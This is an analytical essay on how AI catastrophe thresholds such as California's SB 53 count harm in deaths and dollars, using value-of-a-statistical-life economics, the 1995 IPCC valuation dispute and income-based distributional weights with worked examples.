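Suppose that fraud costs a town $10 million in a normal year, and that a wave of layoffs costs it $20 million. If the fraud happens after the layoffs, when families have already spent their savings, it may lead to evictions and business failures that bring the total to $50 million. A regulator who examines each harm separately will miss the extra $20 million, because it results from the two harms combined.

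Under the single-incident rule, the two original losses count separately. That rule suits a weapon attack, which Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, classes as a linear risk because a person misuses one model and the harm follows directly. Chin also treats a gradual loss of control over AI as a possible catastrophe, alongside the sudden loss of control that companies already test for. Chin adds that some risks arise from interactions between several parties, where nobody can trace the harm to a single one.

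Bales claims only that this route to catastrophe is plausible enough to deserve study. Bales assumes that no single actor comes to dominate the world and that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and largely sets aside the benefits of AI, such as better defences against hackers, which could offset some of the harms. The hardest step to establish is that the harms make one another worse, because societies sometimes respond to one harm in ways that reduce another. For example, a bank might improve its fraud checks after a cyberattack.

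A developer can test whether its model helps someone make a nerve agent, but not how the model's effects will combine with those of a rival's products, a recession and an election. So a law that held each company responsible for the combined result would be hard to apply. Governments could more easily add up the harms, for example by tracking yearly losses across the industry, and then decide whether to change companies' duties.

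The argument is a reason to relax the single-incident rule and widen the list of pathways, but it supports distribution-sensitive thresholds only indirectly. Bales is concerned with existential catastrophe, which destroys the long-term potential of humanity as a whole. On that view, the destruction of a small community adds almost nothing to the risk unless it makes a wider collapse more likely.

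## Does a dollar threshold treat rich and poor alike?

California's law and OpenAI's framework both count harm in people and in dollars. Unlike the count of people, the dollar count gives more weight to victims who own more, since a family with few possessions can lose them all and add almost nothing to the total.

### How many households make a billion dollars?

Suppose household i owns property worth wᵢ and loses hᵢ of it. It cannot lose more property than it has, so

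hᵢ ≤ wᵢ

and a group's total loss is at most its total wealth. A group that owns less than $1 billion altogether can never reach California's financial threshold, even if an attack ruins every member. The 400 people in case B would need to own more than $2.5 million each.

The median American family had a net worth of about $193,000 in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's survey. If we round that to $200,000, just over 5,000 such families would have to lose everything for the losses to exceed $1 billion.

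Household wealth is harder to measure in low-income countries, so it is easier to start from income. Figures in Viscusi and Masterman's *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (2017) imply that average income in low-income countries was about one-ninetieth of the American level. If wealth follows the same ratio, a typical household there owns about $2,200, and some 450,000 households would have to lose everything to reach the threshold. At five people per household, that is more than two million people. The real number could well be higher, because very poor families can save little of what they earn.

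| What each household loses | Households needed to pass $1 billion |
|---|---|
| A $3 million home | 334 |
| Everything a median American family owns, about $200,000 | Just over 5,000 |
| Everything a typical family in a low-income country owns, about $2,200 | About 450,000 |

The example of the $3 million home comes from *Inequality and the Value of a Statistical Life* (2023), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He compares it with a $200,000 home in a poor community and observes that losing the cheaper home may harm its owners' welfare as much or more. A home's market price measures what buyers would pay for it, so it may greatly understate the harm to a family with nowhere else to live.

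Net worth is only a rough guide to the property the law counts, because it subtracts debts. A $300,000 house with a $250,000 mortgage adds only $50,000 to a family's net worth, but a fire that destroys it causes $300,000 of property damage. Where families borrow heavily to buy homes, as they do in the United States, estimates based on net worth overstate how many families would have to lose their property to reach the threshold.

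The number of victims needed to reach $1 billion in damage also changes as wealth does. According to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026), the youngest families grew poorer over the three years to 2025. CBS News' *These 18 million households now rank as the richest in the U.S* reports that the oldest group's wealth rose 37 percent. An attack that wiped out older families' wealth would therefore need about 27 percent fewer victims to reach the threshold than three years earlier, while an attack on young families would need more.

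A dollar total is still useful because it measures the resources destroyed reasonably well, though it measures hardship poorly. Rebuilding a $1 billion port takes $1 billion of labour and materials whoever owns it, and its closure may put poor dockworkers out of work.

### The exchange rate between lives and money

If a threshold treats its dollar amount and its number of people as equally bad, dividing the first by the second gives an exchange rate in dollars per person. The table compares the rates for SB 53 and OpenAI, from the section on company frameworks, with two others.

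| Threshold | People | Money | Implied value per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53, as enacted | 50 | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | 2,000 | $200 billion | $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues' scale, "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

When California's legislators cut the casualty figure from 100 to 50, they doubled the implied value of a life.

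US regulators, by contrast, put an explicit dollar figure on preventing one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which is updated every year, currently gives a value of $14.2 million. This is between the dollars-per-death ratios in California's draft and its final law. At $14.2 million each, 50 deaths equal $710 million, and $1 billion equals about 70 deaths. OpenAI's ratio is seven times the department's figure, and the ratio on the experts' scale is less than a hundredth of it.

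A high ratio means that financial damage must be very large to rank with a death. This suits poor people fairly well, because their lives count fully but they own little property to count. On the experts' scale, a $100 billion loss borne entirely by wealthy investors would rank with a million deaths.

But nobody proposed any of these ratios as the value of a life. The two tests are alternatives, so legislators could set each one at a level they found alarming without trying to make the two equivalent.

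California also counts serious injuries, so "$20 million per death" is too simple. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* values an injury as a fraction of a death: 0.105 if it is serious, 0.266 if severe and 0.593 if critical. By those fractions, 50 serious injuries equal about five deaths, or $75 million. California's threshold treats 50 serious injuries the same as 50 deaths, although the department would value the deaths almost ten times as highly.

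The ratios are therefore more useful for comparing thresholds than for judging any one of them. All the thresholds are meant to describe extreme harm, but their ratios of dollars to deaths differ by a factor of a thousand.

### How economists value a small risk

The value of a statistical life is not a price for any particular person. The Department of Transportation defines it as what people would pay for safety improvements that together prevent one expected death. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to reduce their annual risk of dying by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million and could expect one fewer death. For each person, the calculation is

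value of a statistical life = payment ÷ reduction in risk = $1,000 ÷ 0.0001 = $10 million

The department assumes that the payment rises in proportion to the risk, so the same person would pay $5,000 to remove a risk of five in 10,000. It warns that this assumption fails when the payment is a substantial part of someone's income. A person who earns $50,000 a year cannot pay $1 million to escape a one-in-ten chance of death. The method therefore suits small risks spread over many people much better than a large risk to one village.

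In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts used a victim's expected earnings instead, which made the death of a retired or unemployed person seem to cost almost nothing. Economists now ask people in surveys what they would pay for safety, or infer it from their behavior. Survey answers are hypothetical, and the amounts often don't rise in proportion to the risk. The department relies on wage studies, because employers generally have to pay more to fill dangerous jobs. If workers demand an extra $900 a year to accept an additional one-in-10,000 risk of death, the implied value is $9 million.

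In 2013 the department averaged the results of nine wage studies and got $9.1 million. These studies have to separate the effect of danger on pay from the effects of everything else, and they assume that workers judge the risks accurately. They work best when workers can choose between jobs, and the poorest often cannot.

The value rises with income because an extra dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. It equals the marginal utility of safety (the benefit from a little more safety) divided by the marginal utility of wealth (the benefit from a little more money). Poverty raises the marginal utility of wealth, since money spent on safety would otherwise have gone on food or rent, and this lowers the value. A poor person who pays less to avoid a risk may therefore want to live just as much as a rich one.

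Economists describe the strength of this effect with an income elasticity, ε, the percentage by which the value rises when income rises by 1 percent. To estimate the value in another country, Viscusi and Masterman adjust an American figure:

V(country) = V(US) × [income(country) ÷ income(US)]^ε

Viscusi and Masterman analysed 953 estimates of the value of a statistical life from 68 labour-market studies and found an income elasticity of 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States and just above 1 elsewhere. Starting from $9.6 million for the United States and using an elasticity of 1, they calculated average values of $6.4 million in high-income countries, $1.2 million in upper-middle-income countries, $420,000 in lower-middle-income countries and $107,000 in low-income countries.

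The low-income figure is the least certain. American studies supplied 763 of the 953 estimates, and none came from a low-income country. The figure also depends heavily on the choice of elasticity because the income gap is so large. An elasticity of 0.6 would raise it to about $650,000, while 1.44, an American estimate that the Department of Transportation cites, would reduce it to about $15,000.

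### Why US agencies use one national value

In the United States, the Department of Transportation uses a "single, nationwide value" regardless of the victims' age or income. It does so because its safety rules usually affect a broad cross-section of the public, and for "policy reasons" it does not specify. When a measure has a distinct effect on infants, disabled passengers or the elderly, analysts must leave the value unchanged but tell decision-makers who benefits.

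The department does let income matter over time. It raises the value in line with prices and median real earnings, using an elasticity of 1. From 2012 to 2015, prices rose by 3.23 percent and real earnings by 1.79 percent, so the calculation was

$9.14 million × 1.0323 × 1.0179 = $9.6 million

The value of a statistical life has risen by more than half since 2012. At that pace it would pass $20 million around 2035, but California's $1 billion threshold isn't adjusted for inflation or income.

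Legal Planet's *Should We Use Regulation to Reduce Inequality* (2023) gives an ethical reason for a uniform value: society has a duty to devote equal resources to protecting each member's life. Many economists object that this overrides what people would choose for themselves. Farrow's *When All Lives Matter Equally* (2021) shows that a uniform value also implies a distributional weight. If a poorer person would pay half as much as a richer one for the same reduction in risk, an agency that values the reduction equally for both is giving the poorer person's dollars twice the weight of the richer person's.

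Agencies disagree about whether the value should be the same for everyone. The Consumer Product Safety Commission proposed in 2023 to double it for children, and Viscusi told the commission that there was "no sound rationale" for its approach, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

### The dispute over the 1995 climate report

Using a national average avoids the question of how to compare lives in rich and poor countries. In 1995 that question caused a deadlock at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. A team that included the economist David Pearce had written a chapter on the cost of climate damage. The team valued an expected death at $1.5 million in wealthy countries, $300,000 in middle-income countries and $100,000 in poor ones, according to *Taking "All Men Are Created Equal" Seriously*.

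India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, called the calculations "absurd and discriminatory". The journalist Fred Pearce reported in *Global row over value of human life* (1995) that in July delegates from India, China, Brazil, Cuba and other countries vetoed a summary of the work. They wanted the same value for every life, preferably the higher one.

David Pearce refused to revise the chapter. The economists argued that they were reporting how people value risks, and that income affects what people will pay to avoid them. Pearce accepted that a common value might be legitimate, but said that the IPCC had not asked for one and that there was no scientific basis for using the highest. In an interview with Times Higher Education, he warned that valuing everyone equally would mean "allocating all our national income to life-saving". He was exaggerating, but a poor country that spent $1.5 million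 to prevent each expected death could have little left for schools or food.

Meyer and Cooper (1995), in *A Recalculation of the Social Costs of Climate Change*, replied that the economists should have asked what compensation people facing harm would accept, not what they would pay to avoid it. A farmer with $500 cannot pay more than $500 to keep a field from flooding, but could reasonably demand much more from whoever floods it. Because past and present consumption in rich countries was causing most of the damage, Meyer and Cooper thought rich-country rates of compensation were appropriate. Meyer also pointed out that the economists assumed incomes in poor countries would stay low, while other IPCC work on emissions assumed they would grow.

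An invented example shows what was at stake. Suppose climate change kills 1,000 people in rich countries and 9,000 in poor ones.

| Value per death | Total damage | Share from deaths in poor countries |
|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million in rich countries, $100,000 in poor ones | $2.4 billion | 37.5% |
| $240,000 everywhere, the average | $2.4 billion | 90% |
| $1.5 million everywhere | $15 billion | 90% |

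David Pearce said that averaging the values would not change the study's overall conclusions much, and in this example the total does not change. But averaging more than doubles poor countries' share of the damage, and using the higher value multiplies the total by more than six. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* describes both effects and concludes that there was no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries.

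Meyer and Cooper estimated the damage in 2050 at 12 to 130 percent of world output, compared with 1.5 to 2 percent in the draft chapter. Valuing lives equally explains only part of the difference, because they also allowed for more warming, included deaths from malaria and malnutrition, and priced other kinds of damage at rich-country rates.

That last change is the closest to the problem with a dollar threshold. The economists had valued a hectare of wetland in China at a tenth of one in a rich country, partly because they put a lower value on its recreational use. Meyer and Cooper thought this indefensible, but conceded that the case for equal values was less absolute for land than for lives. SB 53 similarly counts lives equally but property at whatever it is worth. Its casualty test therefore already meets the delegates' demand for equality, but under its financial test the same loss still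 counts for less in a poorer place.

Another critic, Fearnside, wrote in *The value of human life in global warming impacts* that unequal values were "morally unacceptable to most of the world" and proposed giving human life a money value of zero in the calculations. This keeps lives out of the money total, so nobody has to price them. A threshold with separate tests for deaths and dollars has the same advantage.

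### Does an equal value help the poor if they have to pay?

Sunstein argues that whether valuing everyone's safety equally helps poor people depends on who pays for it. He imagines poor people who would pay $10 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of death, which implies a value of $1 million per life, and a government that uses the national average of $10 million. The government will approve measures that cost up to $100 per person to remove the same risk.

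| What the government does | Who pays | Effect of the uniform value on the poor |
|---|---|---|
| Funds safety programmes in poor communities | The government | Very likely helps |
| Protects construction workers | Relatively wealthy people | Likely helps |
| Requires safer cars | Car buyers, including poor ones | Harms |
| Reduces air pollution | Mostly wealthy people | May well help |
| Reduces air pollution | Mostly poor people | Probably harms, unless they receive most of the benefit |

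In the car example, poor buyers must pay $100 for safety worth $10 to them, and would rather have spent the other $90 on something else. Giving extra weight to their safety would make this worse, because the government would then require them to buy more of it. In *The value of a statistical life*, Sunstein (2013) uses the term "Easy Cases" for those in which the people protected must pay for the protection. He thinks both welfare and autonomy usually favour valuing the protection at what they are willing to pay.

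The pollution cases are harder because costs and benefits can fall on different people. In one of Sunstein's examples, poor people pay 51 percent of a $100 million cost and receive 98 percent of a $2 billion benefit, so they pay $51 million and gain $1.96 billion. Even if the whole benefit consists of lives saved and the government values each of those lives at $1 million instead of $10 million, they gain $196 million, still well above what they pay. In another example, they pay 49 percent of an $800 million cost and receive 2 percent of a $1 billion benefit, so they pay $392 million and gain $20 million.

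The argument against a uniform value depends on people understanding the risk and being able to judge what avoiding it is worth. Sunstein accepts that missing information or a behavioural bias could justify a mandate, but he wants evidence that one of these problems exists. That evidence may be easier to find for frontier AI than for cars, since even specialists disagree widely about how likely a disaster is.

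Viscusi and Masterman apply similar reasoning to whole countries. They recommend that governments without good local studies adjust the American value for income. This makes sense when a country is deciding how much of its own money to spend on its own safety. It is much less persuasive when a company in a rich country creates the risk, because the people in danger are not choosing how much safety to buy.

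Hammitt (2020), in *Accounting for the Distribution of Benefits and Costs in Benefit–Cost Analysis*, questions whether measuring benefits and harms in money is neutral, since the choice of unit can change which policy ranks best. Suppose a policy reduces a rich person's risk of death by one in 100,000 and raises a poor person's by five in 100,000. If their values of a statistical life are $20 million and $1 million, the rich person's gain is worth $200 and the poor person's loss $50. The policy has a net benefit of $150, yet it increases the expected number of deaths. Hammitt concludes that the choice of unit is a moral one that no measurement can settle.

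For an AI threshold, Sunstein's question becomes who would bear the burden of stricter safeguards. If a developer and its subscribers pay to make a model safer, a village that never uses the model is protected without paying, much like the construction workers. But if the developer responds by withdrawing a cheap AI medical assistant from poor countries, patients there bear the burden by losing access to medical advice.

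## Should a loss to poorer people count for more?

Economists can adjust a dollar total for the victims' means by multiplying each person's loss by a distributional weight, which is larger for poorer people. The British government has a formula for such weights. If the households in case D live on a twentieth of the reference level of consumption, the formula would raise their $80 million loss to about $3.9 billion, well above California's threshold. If the people who bear the firms' $1.2 billion loss in case C live on twice the reference level, it would reduce that loss to about $0.49 billion, below the threshold. The size of the adjustment depends on how fast the value of a dollar falls as people get richer. Economists disagree about that rate, and about whether to use weights at all.

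### From the value of a dollar to a weight

An extra dollar matters less the richer a person is, an effect that economists call diminishing marginal utility. To put numbers on it, they usually assume that someone who consumes c dollars' worth of goods and services in a year has a utility, or level of wellbeing, of

u(c) = c^(1−η) ÷ (1−η)

The symbol η (eta) stands for the elasticity of marginal utility. When η is 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use the natural logarithm of c instead.

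The benefit of one more dollar is the slope of this curve, c^(−η). If a person's consumption rises by 1 percent, the benefit of a further dollar falls by about η percent. The weight on person i compares the slope at that person's consumption, cᵢ, with the slope at a reference level, c_ref:

wᵢ = cᵢ^(−η) ÷ c_ref^(−η) = (c_ref ÷ cᵢ)^η

Someone at the reference level of consumption has a weight of 1. If η is 1, a person with half that consumption has a weight of 2 and a person with a quarter of it has a weight of 4. If η is 2, those weights become 4 and 16. If η is 0, everyone has a weight of 1, which gives the unweighted total that present thresholds use.

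An assessor calculates the weighted harm by multiplying each victim's loss by that victim's weight and adding up the results. Unlike the plain total, this sum can change when the same loss falls on different people. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025) describes the aim as making each recorded dollar represent the same amount of welfare, whatever the person's income.

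### Cases D and C with weights

In case D, 100,000 poor households lose $800 each. Suppose that each consumes $2,000 a year, a twentieth of a $40,000 reference level, and that η is 1.3. Then

weight = (40,000 ÷ 2,000)^1.3 = 20^1.3 ≈ 49

weighted loss = $80 million × 49 ≈ $3.9 billion

The weighted loss would exceed $1 billion for any η above about 0.84, because 20^0.84 is about 12.5, and 12.5 times $80 million is $1 billion.

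This calculation treats every dollar a household loses as equally painful, which is accurate only for small losses. Here $800 is 40 percent of a year's consumption. By the time a household is down to $1,200, losing another dollar hurts almost twice as much as losing the first one did. The exact method takes the whole drop in utility and converts it into dollars at the reference level:

[u(2,000) − u(1,200)] ÷ c_ref^(−η) ≈ $54,200 per household

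For 100,000 households that comes to about $5.4 billion. If the households could borrow and spread the loss evenly over two years, the total would be about $4.5 billion, because no single year would be so bad. People without savings or access to credit usually can't do this.

The figure of $54,200 means that the loss does as much harm as taking one dollar from each of 54,200 people at the reference level. Although the figure is more than a reference household consumes in a year, it doesn't mean that each poor household suffers more than a reference household would if it lost everything.

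In case C, large firms lose $1.2 billion of property. Firms have no standard of living, so the assessor has to ask which people end up poorer. If the whole loss falls on owners who consume $80,000 a year, twice the reference level, then

weight = (40,000 ÷ 80,000)^1.3 ≈ 0.41

weighted loss = $1.2 billion × 0.41 ≈ $0.49 billion

Case C would fall below the threshold with any η above about 0.26, but this result depends heavily on who is assumed to bear the loss. If workers who consume $20,000 a year bore slightly more than a fifth of it, through lost jobs or lower wages, the weighted total would pass $1 billion again. An assessor who considered only the property owners would miss the workers' share.

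### More good per dollar, or priority for the worse off?

The weights so far are utilitarian. A utilitarian wants the largest total wellbeing and favours the poor only because a dollar does more for them. If a rich person and a poor person each lost the same amount of wellbeing, a utilitarian would consider the losses equally bad.

Prioritarians disagree. They hold that a given loss of wellbeing is worse when it happens to someone whose life is already going badly. The legal scholar Matthew Adler defends this view at length in *Well-Being and Fair Distribution* (2012). Prioritarians pass each person's utility through a second curve, g, before adding it up:

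W = g(u₁) + g(u₂) + … + g(uₙ)

The curve g flattens as wellbeing rises, so a loss of a given size counts for more when it falls on someone worse off. Suppose wellbeing runs from 0 to 100 and g is the square root. A fall from 80 to 75 reduces W by 0.28, while a fall from 20 to 15 reduces it by 0.60. A utilitarian would count both falls as 5.

The difference matters most when money is a poor guide to wellbeing. If two people have the same income but one is seriously ill, a weight based on income treats them alike, but a prioritarian who measured overall wellbeing would give extra weight to the ill person. In 2014 Adler, James Hammitt and Nicolas Treich compared utilitarian and prioritarian ways of valuing small reductions in the risk of death. They showed that these methods can rank safety measures differently from willingness to pay.

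For money losses, the second curve acts like a higher η. If it added a constant 0.5 to the 1.3 used above, the weight in case D would be 20^1.8, or about 220, and the weighted loss would be $17.6 billion. *Distributional Weighting and Welfare/Equity Tradeoffs* (2023) recommends using weights to correct for diminishing marginal utility, but not to express a concern about how welfare is distributed. That is a sensible limit for a threshold, at least to begin with, because researchers can look for evidence of how much good a dollar does at different incomes, but how much priority the worse off deserve is a purely moral question.

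### What value should η take?

Evidence on η comes from several kinds of behaviour, none of which measures it directly. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the British finance ministry, Freeman and Groom (2026) put the plausible range for Britain at 1 to 1.5. The longer *Technical Annexes Green Book Discount Rate Review* explains how they derived this range.

One method looks for society's view of money in the tax system. If legislators designed income tax so that everyone gave up the same amount of utility, then

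η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) ÷ ln(1 − average tax rate)

For someone who pays 30 percent tax on the last pound earned and 20 percent overall, this gives ln(0.7) ÷ ln(0.8), or about 1.6. Actual British tax schedules imply about 1.5. But governments also set taxes to raise revenue and keep people working, so tax schedules are an imperfect record of views about fairness. They may also mix the two ideas above, since legislators who give priority to the worse off would choose more progressive taxes.

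Studies of how life satisfaction changes with income put the elasticity of marginal utility of income at about 1.3. Data on how much insurance people buy give about 2.2, although this measures people's dislike of risk in their own lives, not their views about inequality. Pooling the British evidence statistically gives 1.53, with a 95 percent interval of 1.44 to 1.61. In a survey of economists, the mean recommendation was 1.35 and the median was 1.

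Estimates of η based on foreign aid can be below 1. This matters for AI because a frontier model built in California could harm people anywhere, and an η of 0.8 would leave case D just short of the threshold. But aid budgets may reflect how little governments care about foreigners more than how much a dollar would help a poor family abroad, so they seem the weakest of these sources for measuring harm to the victims.

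Another way to test a value of η is to ask what trade-offs it implies. The economist Arthur Okun imagined a government carrying money from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket. If the richer person consumes twice as much, a small transfer raises total welfare as long as less than 50 percent leaks away when η is 1, 58 percent when it is 1.25, and 75 percent when it is 2. With case D's income gap and an η of 1.3, the bucket could lose almost 98 percent and the transfer would still raise total welfare. Anyone who finds that hard to accept has a reason to choose a lower η, or to doubt that a single value applies across such a wide gap.

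Freeman and Groom chose 1.25 by judgement, not from any single method. They also apply diminishing marginal utility to disasters that make a whole society poorer. Each remaining pound matters more in such a disaster, so they recommend placing a higher value on the future benefits of projects that help most in bad times, such as pandemic preparedness.

### Weights in government guidance

Britain has the clearest working example. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's guide to assessing spending proposals, gives this formula for the weight on a group:

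weight = (national median income ÷ group's median income)^1.3

A group with half the national median income has a weight of about 2.5. Analysts first adjust incomes for household size, because the same income supports a single person better than a family of four. A short description is enough if a proposal hardly changes who gains and loses, but analysts should estimate the effects on each group's welfare if redistribution is an aim or the distributional effects are very large. Whenever they use weights, they must also show the unweighted figures.

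The Treasury has not been consistent about η. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026) uses 1.0 to compare richer and poorer generations, while the Green Book uses 1.3 to compare richer and poorer people alive today. Freeman and Groom accept that the two values apply to different questions, but their non-binding recommendation is to use 1.25 for both to keep the guidance simple.

The United States came close to using weights in November 2023, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its instructions to agencies on analysing regulations. The revision allowed agencies to weight costs and benefits by income, with a suggested η of 1.4, which gives a group with half the median income a weight of 2.6. An agency that chose to use weights had to apply them in the same way to all costs and benefits.

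The experiment ended soon after, in early 2025, when President Trump issued an executive order telling the budget office to revoke the new circular and bring back the 2003 version (Federal Register, 2025). The order was mainly about cutting regulation, and required agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. It contained no specific argument against distributional weights.

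The table applies different values of η to the two cases, using the simple weights and the same assumptions about the victims as before.

| η | Where the value comes from | Case D | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Plain dollar total | $80 million | $1.2 billion |
| 1.0 | Treasury, for comparing generations | $1.6 billion | $600 million |
| 1.25 | Freeman and Groom's recommendation | $3.4 billion | $505 million |
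| 1.3 | Green Book weights | $3.9 billion | $487 million |
| 1.4 | US guidance of 2023 | $5.3 billion | $455 million |
| 2.0 | High value | $32 billion | $300 million |

For every value from 1 to 2, the weighted loss is above $1 billion in case D and below $1 billion in case C, although the weighted loss in case D varies twentyfold.

### Climate damage and the choice of reference

Economists have weighted harm across countries most extensively when estimating the social cost of carbon, the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Christian Azar and Thomas Sterner weighted climate damage by income in 1996, soon after the dispute over the IPCC's values for lives in rich and poor countries. Germany's government now uses such weights in its official estimate.

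In *Equity weighting increases the social cost of carbon*, Prest, Rennels and colleagues (2024) calculated how the 2023 American guidance would have changed that cost. The US Environmental Protection Agency had put it at $190 a tonne. With an η of 1.4 and almost no discounting of future people's welfare, the weighted cost was more than $1,300. But η also affects how the model treats risk and future generations, so the team compared weighted and unweighted costs under otherwise identical assumptions. The weights alone multiplied the cost by nearly 8. They multiplied it by roughly 4 to 10 with an η between 1 and 1.5, and by more than 25 with an η of 2.

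The effect is so large because most climate damage falls outside the United States, on people poorer than the median American. A country with a third of American income per person has a weight of nearly 5. Prest and colleagues gave everyone in a country the same weight. They think more local data would probably raise the cost further, because weights rise faster and faster as income falls. If half the households in case D consumed $1,000 a year and half $3,000, the average would still be $2,000, but the simple weighted loss would be about $6.0 billion instead of $3.9 billion.

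Carbon also shows why the reference level needs care. David Anthoff, Cameron Hepburn and Richard Tol explained in 2009 that the choice of which country's income to use as the reference doesn't affect the result of a cost-benefit analysis. A higher reference raises the weighted costs and benefits by the same proportion, like a change of units. Prest and colleagues say the same holds if analysts weight every cost and benefit.

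A catastrophe threshold doesn't meet that condition. The $1 billion in SB 53 is a fixed number, so a higher reference level raises the weighted harm but not the threshold. With a reference of $20,000 instead of $40,000, case D would count as $1.6 billion. With a reference below about $14,000, it would no longer cross the threshold. Legislators who adopted weights would therefore have to choose the reference level and the dollar figure together, and state that the figure refers to losses by people at that income level.

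A reference based on the median American income would give most foreign victims a weight above 1, because that income is above roughly the 90th percentile worldwide, according to Prest and colleagues. California's law already counts a dollar lost abroad the same as a dollar lost at home. With these weights, a dollar lost abroad would usually count for more, which voters might find hard to accept even if the economics is sound.

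### Would taxes do the job better?

People who make the best-known objection to weights accept that a dollar matters more to the poor, but argue that taxes and benefits are a more efficient way to act on it. The legal scholars and economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell made this argument in 1994. A tax on high incomes gives people less reason to earn more. A legal rule that favours the poor has a similar effect, since people lose its advantages as they get richer, but it also distorts the activity it governs, which the tax would not do.

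Suppose a safeguard costs people at the reference level $100 million and prevents $60 million of losses to households with half the reference consumption. With an η of 1.3, those losses count as $148 million, so the safeguard looks worthwhile. But if the government instead raised the $100 million in tax and lost 20 percent of it to administration and reduced work, it could give the same households $80 million in cash, which would be better for them than avoiding $60 million of losses.

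This is a good argument when the people who lose will be compensated. Prest and colleagues note that the people who gain from a policy rarely compensate them. The argument is weaker still across borders, since no tax system takes money from an AI company's shareholders in California and gives it to a family in Bangladesh. Income tax also depends on earnings, so it doesn't compensate a family whose savings are stolen but whose income stays the same. A government could set up a special relief fund, but compensation can take years, as it did after the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal.

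The economist Arnold Harberger raised a related objection in 1978, that weights can make a wasteful project look good because they can let a small gain to the poor outweigh a large cost to everyone else. The leaky bucket shows how much waste a high η would permit.

Weights can also block a worthwhile project. Suppose a safeguard costs people at the reference level $600 million and would certainly prevent the $1.2 billion loss in case C. Society would be $600 million better off, but the safeguard would fail the test because its weighted benefit is only $487 million. *Why Office of Management and Budget's (OMB's) Social Welfare Function*, a critique of the American guidance, warns that weighting property losses creates "potentially substantial inefficiencies" and objects to the "considerable penalty" that the weights impose on households with higher incomes.

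Supporters can reply that efficiency measured in unweighted dollars is not a neutral goal. A policy that takes $80 million from households in case D and gives $100 million to wealthy investors passes an unweighted test, though it almost certainly does more harm than good. Efficiency still matters, because wasted resources help no one. The Treasury's rule of showing both totals is sensible because it lets decision-makers see how much they would give up for a fairer result.

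The same critique raises a problem with weighting deaths. Suppose an agency valued each person's safety at what that person would pay for it. Poorer people would pay less, and the weights would offset this exactly only if the value of a statistical life rose with income at an elasticity of η. American studies suggest that the elasticity is lower. If it were 0.6 and η were 1.4, the life of someone with half the median income would count for about 1.7 times as much as the life of someone at the median. SB 53 avoids this problem because it counts deaths separately from dollars. Legislators could weight the financial half of its threshold without weighting the casualty half.

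### Who chooses the number, and from what data?

Critics also say that weights make a political choice look technical. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Distributional Weights Should Be Dropped from the Draft Circular A-4*, from a research group at George Washington University, argues that policymakers will think they are making a scientific decision when "the value judgment is buried in the numbers". It adds that two sets of results could confuse the public. In a separate comment, the center's *On Draft Circular A4, Behavioral Biases, and Discount Rates* predicted that politically loaded modelling choices would lead to repeated revisions "as the political winds blow", and the reversal in 2025 soon proved it right.

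But leaving weights out is also a value judgement. A plain total has an η of 0, which implies that a dollar does as much good for a millionaire as for someone who can't afford food. None of the studies described above supports that. The critics are right that a formula can hide the choice, and the remedy is to publish the chosen η, the reasons for it and the results with other values. The *Technical Annexes* take a similar view, quoting the economist Partha Dasgupta's remark that "social ethics contains an irremediably democratic element".

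In some cases, the exact value of η does not change the result. Case D crosses the threshold with every value in Freeman and Groom's range. The value matters more when the victims are only moderately poor. If households with half the reference consumption lost $450 million, the loss would count as $900 million with an η of 1 and $1.1 billion with an η of 1.3. A legislature's choice between those values would therefore determine whether such a theft counted as a catastrophe.

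A more practical worry is poor data. *Advice on Guidance*, Blomquist's peer review of the draft American circular, warns that estimates are hard to make for groups about which there is little evidence, and wants the main results to use ordinary market values. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) also discusses problems with models and data. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, however, argues that weighting is feasible for many federal agencies, and sets out methods so that analysts don't give up too early.

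AI companies would face a harder task than those agencies. An agency that regulates power stations can find out who lives near them, but a company assessing a new model doesn't know whose savings a future thief will steal. It would have to guess the victims' incomes as well as the size of the theft. A rough guess may be enough when the victims are very poor. With an η of 1.3, case D crosses the threshold if the households consume less than about $5,700 a year, nearly three times the assumed amount.

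### When weights only trigger scrutiny

Most of these objections are to weights used to decide which projects go ahead, but SB 53's threshold only determines which risks a company must look for, explain and report.

That makes the tax objection much weaker. A duty to investigate a danger moves little money from rich to poor, so there is little redistribution that a tax could do more cheaply. A tax also cannot reveal, before release, that a model would help thieves empty poor people's accounts.

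For thresholds, Harberger's concern about waste becomes a concern about false alarms. With the weight of 49 from case D, losses of $800 each to about 25,400 households would reach $1 billion, compared with 1.25 million households without weights. Companies would have to examine many more possible frauds and might pay less attention to biological weapons. OpenAI gives a similar reason for setting its own threshold so high. Legislators could raise the dollar figure to compensate, but at $4 billion, case D would again fall just below the threshold under the simple calculation.

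Weights below 1 are harder to justify for this purpose. They would excuse a company from looking for the $1.2 billion attack in case C, although looking costs little compared with the damage. If the attack closed a port, the company might also have overlooked the harm to dockworkers. A law could avoid this by counting a harm as catastrophic when either the plain or the weighted total crosses the threshold, much as British analysts have to show both totals.

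The choice of η remains political, because someone has to write a number into the law or decide which official sets it. The data problem also remains, and a developer that wanted to stay below the threshold could make it worse by assuming that a fraud's victims would have average incomes. The state could limit this by publishing standard weights for particular countries and income groups, which would also make companies' results easier to compare.

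All the objections would again apply in full if the threshold decided which models a company could release. The federal FRONTIER Act's standard weighs a model's benefits against its catastrophic risk, so a regulator who gave more weight to poorer people's losses would have to give more weight to their benefits as well. A cheap medical assistant used by poor patients would then count for more, as would a theft from them.

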